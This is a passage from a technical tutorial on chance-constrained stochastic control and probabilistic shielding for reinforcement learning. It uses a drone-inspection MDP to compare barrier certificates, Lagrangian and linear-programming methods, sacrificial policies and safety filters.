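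$$0.25^{16} \times (1 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdots 15) \approx 0.00047$$

so c = 0.00047 works. From x = 0, the probability of leaving within 100 steps is at most 4.7%. The true figure is 0.63%. The certificate overstates the risk more than sevenfold, but it is a proof, and it took one line of arithmetic instead of a grid.

Over unlimited time, c must be zero, and then a useful certificate exists only if the system has somewhere safe to end up. Tkachev and Abate combine a certificate with a grid. The certificate covers a neighbourhood of the safe place, and a finite-step computation on the grid gives the probability of reaching that neighbourhood. For the system with vanishing noise, every state within 0.1 of zero has a safety probability of at least 0.99, so treating this neighbourhood as completely safe adds an error of at most 0.01.

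B is hard to find because it must satisfy the inequality at infinitely many points, and a poor choice gives a valid but useless bound. Gracia and Lahijanian consider barrier methods more conservative than finite models, and note that they often cover only a limited number of steps.

### When the noise distribution is wrong

So far, the noise distribution has been either known or sampled directly. Small errors in this distribution matter most for rare events. If the standard deviation in the bell-curve example is 0.3 instead of 0.25, the exit risk per step rises from 0.0063% to 0.086%, and the probability of surviving 1,000 steps falls from 94% to 42%.

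A distributionally robust controller guards against this by planning for the worst distribution in a set around the estimate $\hat{D}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{D\,:\,d(D, \hat{D}) \le \varepsilon}\ P_s^{\pi, D}[s_k \in C \text{ for all } k \le N]$$

A common choice for d is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Nazeri and colleagues mention earlier work that builds finite models of nonlinear systems from such sets.

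The protection can be very conservative. In the bell-curve example, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.04, so covering the wider one requires ε = 0.04. But the worst distribution within that distance has the outermost 8.5% of the noise moved just past the limits. The robust calculation therefore uses an exit risk of 8.5% per step, a hundred times the risk under the wider curve.

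Over unlimited time, even a tiny ε gives a safety probability of zero, because a set of this kind includes distributions that put a little probability far outside any limit. A designer who knows the range of the noise can exclude these distributions. The region $Q_f$ is then safe under every distribution on that range, so the distribution affects only the probability of reaching $Q_f$.

### More dimensions

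The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 30 cells per variable, four variables need 810,000 cells and six need 729 million. A drone's motion has 12 variables (position, orientation and their rates of change), which would need about $5 \times 10^{17}$ cells. Halving the cell width in every direction, as an error bound may require, multiplies the number of cells by 16 in four dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

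If the noise acts on each variable independently, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of one probability per variable, so the transition table can be factored into smaller ones. With κ cells for each of n variables and |A| actions, a full interval MDP needs $2\kappa^{2n}|A|$ numbers and a factored one only $2n\kappa^{n+1}|A|$. Nazeri and colleagues use this factoring. For the planar robot, the formulas give a 6,750-fold reduction, but the actual reduction was 24-fold, from 80 GB to 3.4 GB, because both versions store only the nonzero entries.

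Factoring can also fail when movements are not independent, as when one gust pushes a robot in two directions. Nazeri and colleagues proved that no factored model can then be sound on that grid, however wide its ranges, unless each cell's probability is still the product of the probabilities for each direction. Factoring shrinks only the table, so the number of cells still grows exponentially.

Simulating the finished controller on the continuous system avoids this growth. If none of M independent runs fails, the probability of staying safe for the length of a run is at least $\beta^{1/M}$ with confidence 1 − β. This bound does not depend on the number of variables, and for 1,000 runs without a failure it is 99.7% at 95% confidence. The test also catches rounding and sampling errors in the grid model, because the simulation does not use the grid's transition table. The bound applies only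 to the starting state, or distribution of starting states, used in the runs, and its accuracy depends on the simulator's.

The test can cover unlimited time if the designer has used worst-case analysis to find a region $Q_f$ and a policy that keeps the system inside it. The controller switches to that policy when the system enters $Q_f$, and a run counts as a success only if it enters $Q_f$ without first leaving C. The success rate minus the statistical margin is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever.

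## Trading safety probability against performance

The average-reward method finds the safest policy without considering the controller's task. From the site, the safest policy sends the drone straight back, so it never inspects anything. In future work, Omidi and colleagues plan to select the best-performing policies among those that are safe enough.

Accepting a slightly lower probability of safety can greatly improve performance. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024) simulated steering a vehicle through a 10 × 10 area for 15 steps, with its total speed as the cost. On their grid model, the safest policy stayed within the limits with probability 94.7% and had a cost of 11.87. The lowest-cost policy with a safety probability of 90% had a cost of 3.63.

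The general problem is to maximise performance under a joint constraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\ E_s^{\pi}\Big[\sum_k r(s_k, a_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_s^{\pi}[s_k \in C \text{ for all } k] \ge \alpha$$

The reward r now measures performance instead of safety. For the drone, it is 1 for every inspection and 0 for everything else. A quantity to be minimized, such as energy use, is a negative reward.

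### What an inspection costs in safety

Suppose the drone starts at the site, where V is 45/46. After an inspection, V is still 45/46 with probability 0.999 and 0 otherwise, so each inspection lowers the expected value of V by 0.001 × 45/46, or about 0.00098. Returning, recovering and staying at the dock leave the expected value unchanged because they are the safest actions in their states. Leaving the dock lowers it by 1/46.

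Over a whole run, the expected value of V therefore starts at 45/46 and falls by 0.00098 for every expected inspection. It can never fall below the policy's safety probability, because V is the highest chance of staying safe from the current state. If n is the expected number of inspections, then

$$0.001 \times \tfrac{45}{46}\, n \;\le\; \tfrac{45}{46} - \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \le 1000\left(1 - \tfrac{46}{45}\alpha\right)$$

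This bound holds for every policy, including those with memory. A policy reaches it if its safety probability is exactly α and it never leaves the dock once it is there. The best expected number of inspections is 80 at α = 0.90, 28.9 at 0.95, 8.4 at 0.97 and zero at 45/46 (about 0.978). Raising α by one percentage point lowers this number by about ten.

### Putting a price on safety

Larger models need an algorithm. Schmid and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, developed one for runs of a fixed length N.

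The best action can depend on whether a violation has already occurred, so the method adds the yes-or-no entry described earlier to the state as a memory bit b. The bit is 1 until the first violation and 0 afterward, so its expected value at the end of the run is the safety probability. The drone doesn't need this bit because its crash state already records the failure.

The next step replaces the constraint with a price. The controller receives a bonus λ if the run ends without a violation, and maximises

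$$E_s^{\pi}\Big[\sum_k r(s_k, a_k)\Big] + \lambda\, P_s^{\pi}[s_k \in C \text{ for all } k]$$

This is the Lagrangian of the problem, apart from the constant λα. For a fixed λ, it is an ordinary MDP without a constraint, and a backward recursion solves it. Let $J_n(s, b)$ be the best achievable total with n steps left. Then $J_0(s,b) = \lambda b$ and

$$J_{n+1}(s,b) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, J_n(s', b') \Big\}$$

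where b′ equals b if s′ is in C and 0 otherwise. Once b is 0, the bonus is lost, so the best policy from there on simply maximises the reward. It does not depend on λ and needs computing only once.

Raising λ never makes the optimal policy less safe. Suppose policy A, with total reward $R_A$ and safety probability $V_A$, is optimal at λ, and B is optimal at a higher price λ′. Then

$$R_A + \lambda V_A \ge R_B + \lambda V_B \quad \text{and} \quad R_B + \lambda' V_B \ge R_A + \lambda' V_A$$

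Adding the two gives $(\lambda' - \lambda)(V_B - V_A) \ge 0$, so B is at least as safe as A. The right λ can therefore be found by bisection. Each step solves the problem for a λ in the middle of the current range, then keeps the lower half if the resulting policy's safety probability reaches α and the upper half otherwise.

The search can start with the range from zero to the largest possible gain in reward divided by the amount by which the safest policy's safety probability exceeds α. For the drone with α = 0.95, the upper end is 1000/(45/46 − 0.95), or about 35,400. According to Schmid and colleagues, the error in the total reward is at most a quarter of the width of the remaining range, so 20 halvings would bring the error below 0.01 inspections.

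### Why the optimal policy may need a coin toss

The drone has no deadline, but its expected number of inspections is finite, so the same method works. Inspecting forever has an expected reward of 1,000 and no bonus, while returning at once has an expected reward of 45λ/46. Inspecting forever is optimal until λ reaches 1,022.2, above which returning at once is optimal. The safety probability jumps from 0 to 0.978 at this threshold, so no λ gives a policy with a safety probability of 0.95.

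The solution is a mixed policy. Before the run starts, the controller tosses a biased coin to choose between two deterministic policies, then follows the chosen one throughout. If the safer policy has safety probability $v_1$ and the other $v_0$, the controller chooses the safer one with probability

$$\frac{\alpha - v_0}{v_1 - v_0}$$

The overall safety probability is then exactly α. In the drone example, depending on the coin toss, the drone returns at once with probability 0.95/0.978 = 0.971 or inspects forever with probability 0.029, so the expected number of inspections is 28.9.

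No other policy with safety probability V ≥ α has a higher reward R than the mixture. At the switching multiplier λ*, both policies attain the maximum M of R + λ*V, and so does the mixture. The mixture's safety probability is exactly α, so its reward is M − λ*α. Any other policy has a reward of at most M − λ*V, which is no larger than M − λ*α when V ≥ α.

Cordiano and colleagues extended the memory bit and the violation penalty λ to unlimited time with discounted costs. Because costs are discounted but violations are not, the best action depends on the time step, so they add the current discount weight $\gamma^k$ to the state. They raise λ when the policy's risk exceeds the allowed risk and lower it when the risk is below, instead of using bisection. If no policy is safe enough from a given starting state, λ grows without limit.

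The paper also concludes that the method ends with a deterministic policy that is both optimal and safe enough. The proof assumes that the risk of the successive policies converges, which the drone example violates. With discounting, an inspection at step k earns a reward of $\gamma^k$ and incurs a risk penalty of 0.00098λ, so the drone inspects until the reward drops below the penalty and then returns. It can make 29 inspections, with a risk of 4.97%, or 30, with a risk of 5.07%. As λ approaches the value at which the thirtieth inspection's reward equals its penalty, the policy can keep switching between the two. Only a random mixture of the two uses the full 5%. Choosing 29 inspections loses very little here, but in general the gap between neighbouring policies can be large.

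### The trade-off curve

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its safety probability on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies gives any point on the line segment between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. The upper edge of this region is the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which gives the best reward at each safety probability. Its slope is λ. For the drone at the site, the curve is a straight line from 1,000 inspections at a safety probability of 0 to no inspections at 0.978.

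The curve lets the designer see how much performance is lost at each α before choosing one. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) computes such a curve for a continuous-time system because, as here, a controller that only maximises the probability of success can become very conservative.

Schmid and colleagues compared their curve with that of an older method based on Boole's inequality. The older method adds a penalty λ for every step outside C, while their exact method adds it only once per run that leaves C. In one test, a vehicle moved at constant speed for 20 steps, and the cost was lowest in the middle of the map, which was forbidden. For a safety probability of 0.6, the exact method found a policy with a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the older method. For 0.1, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. Part of the gap at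 0.1 arose because the older method overestimated the risk. When they kept the penalty per step but calculated each policy's true safety probability, the cost fell from 4,113 to 3,330.

The per-step penalty λ can even make the safest policy unattainable. Suppose one policy fails with probability 0.1 at the first step and then stays outside C for three steps, and another fails with probability 0.2 at the last step. Their expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so the older method ranks the riskier policy higher for every positive λ.

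### Linear programs with a safety constraint

Bisection approaches the optimal price without necessarily reaching it. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues' 2024 paper replaces it with two linear programs. In the first, λ is a variable alongside the values J:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\; J}\ J_N(s_0, 1) - \lambda\alpha$$

subject to $J_0(s,b) \ge \lambda b$ and, for every action,

$$J_{n+1}(s,b) \ge r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, J_n(s', b')$$

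Here $s_0$ is the starting state. The signs differ from the paper's because the paper minimises a cost. For the drone at the site, the best total for a given λ is the larger of 1,000 and 45λ/46. Subtracting 0.95λ gives a function with a minimum of 28.9 at λ = 1,022.2. This minimum is again the best expected number of inspections.

The first program determines λ, but its values J can be too high in states other than the starting state, which can lead to wrong actions. The second program keeps λ fixed and gives every state a positive weight, which lowers all the values to their true level. The remaining steps find the lowest-cost policy and the safest policy among those that are optimal for this λ, and mix the two.

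In one of the paper's tests, the vehicle had to reach a target with probability 60%. The two policies reached it with probabilities of 51.7% and 64.0%, at costs of 10.45 and 13.57. Using the safer policy in about two thirds of runs gave exactly 60%, at a cost of 12.55. These figures are for a coarse model with 11 × 11 grid points and 12 actions. In 10,000 simulated runs of the continuous system, the success rate was 55.8%.

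Over unlimited time, the dual program from the average-reward method can include the safety constraint directly. Ávila and Junca did this to maximise the probability of reaching a target set A while keeping the probability of ever entering a bad set B at or below ε. A run that enters B continues and may still reach A, unlike in the reach-avoid problem.

Trading safety probability against performance can require memory, as an example with five states shows. In one state, the system can take a route through B that is certain to reach the target, or a route that avoids B but may fail to reach it. A run that has already visited B loses nothing by taking the certain route, while a run that has not would use up some of the allowed risk. The best action in that state therefore depends on whether the run has already visited B.

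Their program adds a bit i to the state, which is 0 until the run enters B and 1 afterwards, and it makes A closed. It keeps the flow constraints of the dual program and adds one inequality:

$$\max_{z,\,y \ge 0}\ \sum_{s \in A}\sum_{i,\,a} z(s, i, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,\,a} z(s, 1, a) \le \varepsilon$$

Because i never returns to 0, the long-run share of time with i = 1 equals the probability of ever entering B, so the inequality constrains that probability. Similarly, the share of time in C equals the safety probability when violations are absorbing. The multiplier λ does not appear in the program, but the solver returns it as the dual variable of the inequality.

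On a 100 × 20 grid with wind and obstacles, the program had a solution from more starting states when ε was larger. In 500 simulated runs, the object avoided obstacles until it hit one, and then stopped avoiding the rest.

The same approach gives the drone's best number of inspections. We put all the starting weight on the site, maximise y(site, inspect) and require z(dock, stay) ≥ 0.95. The solution has y = 28.9 for inspecting, 1.056 for returning and 0.106 for recovering. The usual rule for turning these frequencies into actions gives a policy that needs no memory. At each visit to the site, the drone returns with probability 1.056/(28.9 + 1.056), or about 3.5%, and otherwise inspects.

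The rule fails if the drone starts at its dock. The optimal solution then has z = 0.95 for staying and y = 0.05 for leaving, which means 5% of drones leave and inspect until they crash, and the rest never fly. The expected number of inspections is 50. But the rule uses z wherever z is positive, so every drone stays and makes no inspections. No stationary policy that meets the safety constraint can do better, because a drone that leaves the dock with a fixed positive probability at each step will keep leaving until it crashes, which is certain to happen eventually.

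The same problem can arise in Ávila and Junca's program, although they state that the rule always gives an optimal policy there. Suppose a run can either wait forever or reach the target through B, and ε = 0.5. The program sends half of the runs to the target, while the rule makes all of them wait. Tossing the coin once, at the start, solves both problems. Stationary deterministic policies are enough to maximise safety alone, but a constraint on safety can require randomness and memory even when failures are absorbing.

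### Sacrificial runs

At α = 0.95, three quite different plans give the drone at the site the best expected number of inspections.

| Plan | Expected inspections | Safety probability | Average inspections in a run that stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect until the crash in 2.9% of runs, return at once in the others | 28.9 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Return with probability 3.5% at each visit to the site | 28.9 | 0.95 | 28.9 |
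| Return after 29 inspections in 70% of runs and after 30 in the others | 28.9 | 0.95 | 29.3 |

We can check the last row using the probability that a drone survives K inspections and then returns safely, which is $0.999^K \times 45/46$. This is 0.9503 for K = 29 and 0.9493 for K = 30. The expected numbers of inspections are $1000(1 - 0.999^K)$, or 28.6 and 29.6, which are below K because some drones crash before finishing. Weighting the two cases by 70% and 30% gives a safety probability of 0.95 and 28.9 inspections.

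In the first plan, 97.1% of flights achieve nothing, and the rest are certain to crash. The plan meets the 95% safety requirement only if the probability is calculated before the coin toss. Bisection still returns this plan, because the method mixes the two deterministic policies on either side of the Lagrange multiplier at which the optimal policy switches.

Under the standard formulation, sacrificing some drones is strictly better than the patient plan when the drones start at the dock. The patient plan averages 28.9 inspections, since the drone reaches the site with certainty and then does as before. Sacrificing 5% of the drones averages 50, because the others never leave the dock and so avoid the risk of the return flight.

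Schmid and colleagues recognised this defect in the 2023 paper. They write that the standard problem makes the controller fail on purpose to reduce the expected cost, and call the resulting policies controversial for many applications. In one of their tests, a vehicle that had entered the forbidden area kept driving through it, because leaving would no longer restore the bonus. This policy had an average cost of 7,260, compared with 7,580 for a method that penalised every step in the area and so made the vehicle leave quickly. Both had a safety probability of 0.9.

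In another test, a fishery's population had to stay above 13 units over 100 steps with probability 0.75. Below that level, it almost never recovered. The standard formulation gave a policy that fished heavily early on and, if the stock collapsed, caught whatever was left, for a total catch of 130.1 units. With the per-step penalty, the policy held back until near the end but still crashed the stock deliberately, for a total catch of 121.7 units.

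The behaviour can make sense where violations do little harm, as when a building gets too warm on the days when cooling is most expensive. The 2023 paper describes the standard problem as suitable for tasks that restart many times from the same state and whose constraint no longer matters once violated.

### Counting only the safe runs

In June 2026, Schmid and colleagues proposed to count the cost of safe runs only. The obvious way to do this is to set the cost of every unsafe run to zero, but then the controller could make an expensive run unsafe just to get rid of its cost. They therefore give each run a weight between 0 and 1, which the optimisation chooses together with the policy:

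$$\min_{\pi,\,w}\ E[\,w \times \text{cost}\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[\,w \times \mathbf{1}\{\text{safe}\}\,] \ge \alpha$$

Here **1**{safe} is 1 if the run is safe and 0 otherwise. An unsafe run contributes nothing to the constraint, so its best weight is 0. With a multiplier λ on the safety constraint, giving a safe run a weight of 1 adds its cost minus λ to the objective, so the best weight is 1 if the run costs less than λ and 0 if it costs more. A run that costs more than λ can stay safe with a weight of 0, so the controller gains nothing by making it fail.

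The weight depends on the total cost of the run, so the state must also include the cost so far. The problem is then a constrained MDP again, and dynamic programming with a search over λ solves it.

The main example is a delivery robot that must, with probability at least 0.6, reach a target within 15 steps without entering a forbidden area. The cost is the robot's total speed. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes stayed near its starting point instead of delivering, which costs almost nothing, and otherwise took a long, safe route. Under the new formulation, it took a shorter and riskier route. In 1,000 simulated runs of each policy, successful deliveries cost 21.8 on average with the standard policy and 19.7 with the new one.

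They repeated the comparison on four obstacle courses, again with α = 0.6:

| Course | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | All runs, standard | All runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

The difference comes from the failed runs. Their cost was below 1 on every course under the standard policy, because the robot barely moved, and between 4.1 and 6.9 under the new policy, because the robot was trying to reach the target when it failed.

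The two formulations also have different trade-off curves. On the course with the slit, lowering α under the standard formulation did not change the cost of a successful run and only increased the number of robots that stayed at the start. Under the new formulation, a lower α let the robot use the slit as a shortcut, and successful runs cost 16.99 at a success rate of 96%, 14.61 at 64% and 12.41 at 46%.

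For the drone, the new objective counts inspections only in runs that stay safe. The sacrificial plan then scores zero and the patient plan 27.8, whether the drone starts at the site or the dock. The optimal policy depends on how many inspections the drone has already made. With weight λ on the probability of staying safe, a drone at the site that has made c inspections loses 0.001(c + λ) in expectation from one more, and gains 0.999. It therefore continues while c + λ is below 999 and then returns. At λ = 970, it is indifferent about the thirtieth inspection, which gives the mixture of 29 and 30 inspections.

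The remedy raises the average cost over all runs, by 27% on the simple course. The extra state also makes the computation much larger, because the grid grows from 50 × 50 positions to 50 × 50 × 225. Solving it for a single λ took 80 to 110 seconds. Training a neural network instead avoids the grid, but it took 91 to 132 minutes per course, and its successful runs had a higher cost on three of the four courses.

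The weights can also hide high-cost runs. Only a share α of the runs has to count, so with α = 0.6 the optimisation may ignore the cost of the other 40%, including safe ones. Policies with different safety probabilities can also be equally good under this objective. In a one-step example from the paper, doing nothing has zero cost but always fails, and acting costs 1 and succeeds half the time. With α = 0.25, the controller can act in half of the runs and count every success, or act in every run and count half of the successes. Both score 0.25, but the second is twice as safe. Schmid and colleagues solve a further problem to pick the safest of the optimal policies, though they found no such ties in their larger tests.

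Researchers in probabilistic model checking had studied similar objectives earlier. *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (2019) distinguishes two of them. The partial expectation is the average reward over all runs, counting a run's reward only if it reaches its goal. The conditional expectation divides the partial expectation by the probability of reaching the goal, which gives the average reward of a successful run. With unlimited time, the drone's goal would be to end up at the dock, and the patient plan has a partial expectation of 27.8 inspections and a conditional expectation of 29.3.

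The conditional expectation is a poor objective on its own. A drone that returns after K inspections has made at least K in every safe run, so the conditional expectation grows without limit as K increases, while the safety probability falls to zero. The partial expectation avoids this problem because it also falls when few runs are safe. But without a constraint, it is highest at about 1,000 inspections, where only 36% of drones return.

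*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) covers a case close to what Omidi and colleagues have in mind, in which the designer wants the best performance among the policies with the highest possible success probability. It proves that some deterministic policy without memory maximises the partial expectation among these policies, and that a linear program finds it. The program multiplies each reward by the highest success probability from the current state, because that is the chance that the reward will count. This helps only when several policies achieve the highest success probability. From the site, the drone has only one safest choice, so there is nothing left to optimise.

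### Where safe runs end up

All of the drone's inspections happen early. Over unlimited time, any positive α requires some runs to stay in C forever. In a finite model, as explained earlier, a run that keeps returning to states outside the fully safe set eventually leaves C, so with probability 1 the runs that stay in C eventually enter the fully safe set and remain there.

The long-run average reward of the safe runs thus depends only on the reward the controller can collect inside the fully safe set. The drone can only sit at its dock there, so its long-run inspection rate is zero for every α > 0. The rate is also zero for α = 0, because a drone that keeps inspecting eventually crashes. Lowering α allows more inspections before the drone docks permanently, but it doesn't raise the long-run rate.

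Where the fully safe set has several parts, α can still influence the average by deciding which part a run reaches. In the earlier example with a near dock that pays 0.5 per step and a far one that pays 1, only the flight to the far dock is risky, with a crash probability of 0.1. If the drone flies to the far dock in a share q of runs, the safety probability is 1 − 0.1q and the average reward is 0.5 + 0.4q. The best average for α between 0.9 and 1 is therefore

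$$0.5 + 4(1 - \alpha)$$

which is 0.5 at α = 1, 0.7 at 0.95 and 0.9 at 0.9. Once a run has reached its dock, α makes no difference to what it earns there.

Sacrificial runs can also keep earning more reward indefinitely if the system can keep working after a violation. Suppose the best long-run average reward is 1 per step in the fully safe set and 3 per step for a controller that ignores the limits. At α = 0.95, a system that starts in the fully safe set can then average 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1 by deliberately violating the limits in 5% of runs. Counting reward only from safe runs removes this incentive.

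A designer who wants the drone to keep inspecting has two options. One is to change the machine or its surroundings so that the fully safe set includes useful work, for example by making inspections free of risk. The other is to require safety only up to a deadline. Over 51 steps, a drone that starts at the site can inspect the whole time with a safety probability of 0.95, and it makes about 50 inspections on average instead of 28.9. But the requirement gives no protection after step 51, when the drone may still be at the site and has yet to make the risky flight home.

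## Safety probabilities for learned controllers

The methods so far compute the whole policy from a model. Reinforcement learning instead improves a policy by trial and error, gradually favouring actions that led to higher rewards. This works for tasks that are too complicated to plan, but the learner also tries dangerous actions. A shield blocks or replaces these actions, and it can use safety probabilities to identify them.

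### How a shield works

The designer first models the part of the system that affects safety. One test in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses a Pacman game in which the agent collects coins and must avoid a ghost. The safety model leaves out the coins because they don't affect whether the ghost catches the agent, but it still has more than 100,000 states.

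The next step is to compute V and, from it, a safety value for every action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

This is the probability of staying safe if the controller takes action a now and the safest actions from then on. For the drone, the values are:

| State | Action | Safety value |
|---|---|---|
| dock | stay | 1 |
| dock | go | 0.9783 |
| site | inspect | 0.9773 |
| site | return | 0.9783 |
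| edge | recover | 0.7826 |

Finally, the shield needs a rule for blocking actions. The classical rule allows an action only if its safety value is 1. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two strengths of classical shields, which make any controller safe and never interfere with one that is already safe. But the rule also blocks any action with a positive risk, however small, so the drone could never leave its dock.

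### Why a threshold fails

Relaxing the shield to allow every action with a safety value of at least 0.95 can let the drone crash with probability 1. Inspecting at the site has a value of 0.9773, so the shield allows it. If the drone survives, it is at the site again, where the value is still 0.9773, so the shield allows another inspection. A learner that earns a reward for each inspection will keep inspecting until the drone crashes.

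The safety value of 0.9773 is for a drone that inspects once and then takes the safest actions, which this learner never does. Changing the threshold does not help, because any threshold up to 0.9773 allows unlimited inspections and any higher one allows none.

Another common rule blocks an action if its risk is more than a fixed multiple of the safest action's risk. Inspecting is about 1.045 times as risky as returning, so this rule also allows either all inspections or none. The safest action at the dock has no risk, so the rule never allows the drone to leave.

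Many shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead and can miss later risks. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an agent that chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but can lead to an unsafe state. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the final policy failed in 40.1% of runs, the same as without a shield. When it looked at least 100 steps ahead, the policy never failed, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

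### Adding a risk budget to the state

To prevent unlimited inspections, the shield has to keep track of the risk already taken. The 2025 method of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall does this by adding a budget q to the state, which is the probability of failure still allowed from now on. At each step, the learner chooses an action and also a budget b(s') for every possible next state. The shield imposes two conditions:

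$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad b(s') \ge 1 - V(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

The first condition requires the average next budget to be no larger than the current one. The second requires each budget to be at least the lowest achievable risk, so the safest action is always available. If the learner chooses randomly among several actions, the first condition applies to the average over those actions.

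Together, the two conditions limit the probability of a crash. A crashed drone has a budget of 1, because V is 0 after a crash. The average budget after n steps is therefore at least the probability that the drone has crashed by then. This average never exceeds the starting budget, so a drone that starts with a budget of 0.05 crashes with probability at most 0.05, whatever the learner does.

For example, suppose a drone is at the site with a budget of 0.05 and its controller chooses to inspect. The drone crashes with probability 0.001, and a crash uses a budget of 1. If it doesn't crash, its budget can be at most (0.05 − 0.001)/0.999, or about 0.0490. After 29 inspections without a crash, the budget is 0.02203, just above the minimum risk of 0.02174. The shield then allows another inspection with a probability of at most 30%, and otherwise the drone must return. The result is the same mixture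 of 29 and 30 inspections as the patient plan in the previous section.

The guarantee holds for every run, during and after training, if the safety model is correct. But it limits only the risk of each run, not the total number of failures. With a risk budget of 0.05 per flight, the expected number of crashes in 1,000 training flights could be as high as 50.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also proved that the best policy the shield allows earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the constraint. The shield therefore allows the sacrificial plan. A drone at the dock can leave with probability 5%, with a budget of 1, and otherwise stay with a budget of 0.

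In practice, an algorithm approximates the minimum risks. The approximation must never be too low, so the 2025 paper uses interval iteration, described earlier. If some policy has a risk strictly below the limit, the loss of reward shrinks to zero as the approximation improves.

The tests covered six environments with 81 to about 100,000 states and maximum failure probabilities of 0.1% to 5%. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training in all of them. It learned somewhat more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield, especially when it had to cross a bridge over lava, where the direct route was too risky and it had to find a detour. Two standard algorithms that limit the expected cost also learned to respect the constraint, but neither reached a high reward in every environment.

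Ohlmann and colleagues extended the idea of adding probabilities to the state to the nested safety requirements described earlier.

### Why no shield keeps both classical strengths

Heck and colleagues proved that, for any allowed failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield is both safe and fully permissive.

Suppose a drone starts a mission and the wind carries it to site A or site B, each with probability 1/2. At either site it can land safely or do something that is certain to make it crash. The allowed crash probability is 1/2. A controller that crashes at only one site, whether A or B, is safe enough, but one that crashes at both is not.

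Suppose the drone is at A and the controller chooses to crash. A fully permissive shield must allow this, since the controller might land safely at B. By the same reasoning, it must allow a crash at B. But then it also allows the controller that crashes at both. The shield observes only one run, but whether the controller is safe also depends on what it would have done in other runs.

The budget method avoids this problem because the learner provides more information. Before the wind determines the site, the learner must divide the budget of 1/2 between the two sites, for instance as 1 at A and 0 at B. The impossibility result covers shields that are given only the run so far and the controller's choice of action, which is all that many existing controllers can provide.

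For such controllers, Heck and colleagues propose several alternatives. An **optimistic shield** assumes that the controller would have taken the safest actions in all the runs that did not happen. It adds up the extra risk along the current run,

$$\sum_{k} P[\text{the run so far}]\,\big(V(s_k) - Q(s_k, a_k)\big)$$

and allows only the safest actions once the next choice would push the sum above V(s₀) − α. For the drone at the site with α = 0.95, this allowance is 0.0283.

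The optimistic shield never blocks a safe controller, but it can allow an unsafe one. If the drone starts by inspecting, the shield correctly stops it after 29 inspections. But if the drone returns at once, it reaches the dock with probability 0.9, and the shield then lets it fly out again and inspect 9 times. With probability 0.08 it instead comes back to the site through the edge, and the shield then lets it inspect 447 times, because the unlikely route gives each inspection a small weight. Each run stays within the allowance, but the policy as a whole crashes with probability 7.7%.

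A **pessimistic shield** instead assumes that the controller would have taken the most dangerous actions elsewhere. It is always safe but can be very strict. For the drone, it allows only the safest actions, because even a docked drone could fly out and inspect until it crashes.

A **saturated shield** lies between these two. It is safe, but allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. Such shields always exist, and usually there are many. In the example with two sites, one saturated shield allows a crash only at A and another only at B.

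Heck and colleagues build shields of this kind by starting with one that allows only the safest actions. They then go through the choices a controller made in past runs and add each one if every policy the shield would then allow is still safe. They can do this from recorded data or while the system operates, updating the shield after each run.

Updating the shield during a run would be unsafe. It would allow a crash at A because it had not yet allowed one at B, and in another run it would do the reverse. A controller that always chooses to crash would then crash at A in some runs and at B in others.

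One of their tests had a delivery drone with a controller that ignored safety. The allowed failure probability was 20%.

| Shield | Choices allowed | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24.0% |
| Only the safest actions | 20.7% | 0% |
| Fixed extra risk allowed per action | 100% | 24.0% |
| Built from past runs during operation | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Built from recorded data | 65.6% | 20.0% |
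| Built from recorded data, ignoring the history | 23.9% | 5.4% |

The constructed shields allowed two to three times as many choices as the strict one and still met the limit. The last row shows that much of this gain came from remembering the history. But when the controller acted at random in the same task, the two shields that remember the history allowed 72% of choices, no more than the strict one, probably because random runs rarely repeat. The shield that ignores the history allowed 81%.

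### Filtering without loss of performance

Control engineers often call a component that overrides unsafe actions a **safety filter**. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the performance a learner eventually reaches. The theorem requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

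The filter passes an action unchanged if every possible next state is in the fully safe set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that keeps the system there. Every policy behind the filter is safe, and every fully safe policy passes through it unchanged, so the best policy behind the filter is also the best fully safe policy. The learner can treat the filter as part of its environment, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounted rewards also converges with the filter. The system must start in the fully safe set, and the same filter must stay in place after training.

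The comparison is with the best fully safe policy, which may perform poorly. The drone's fully safe set contains only the dock, so with this filter the drone never inspects anything. No other zero-risk policy inspects anything either, but a designer who accepts a 5% risk could get about 29 inspections per flight from the site.

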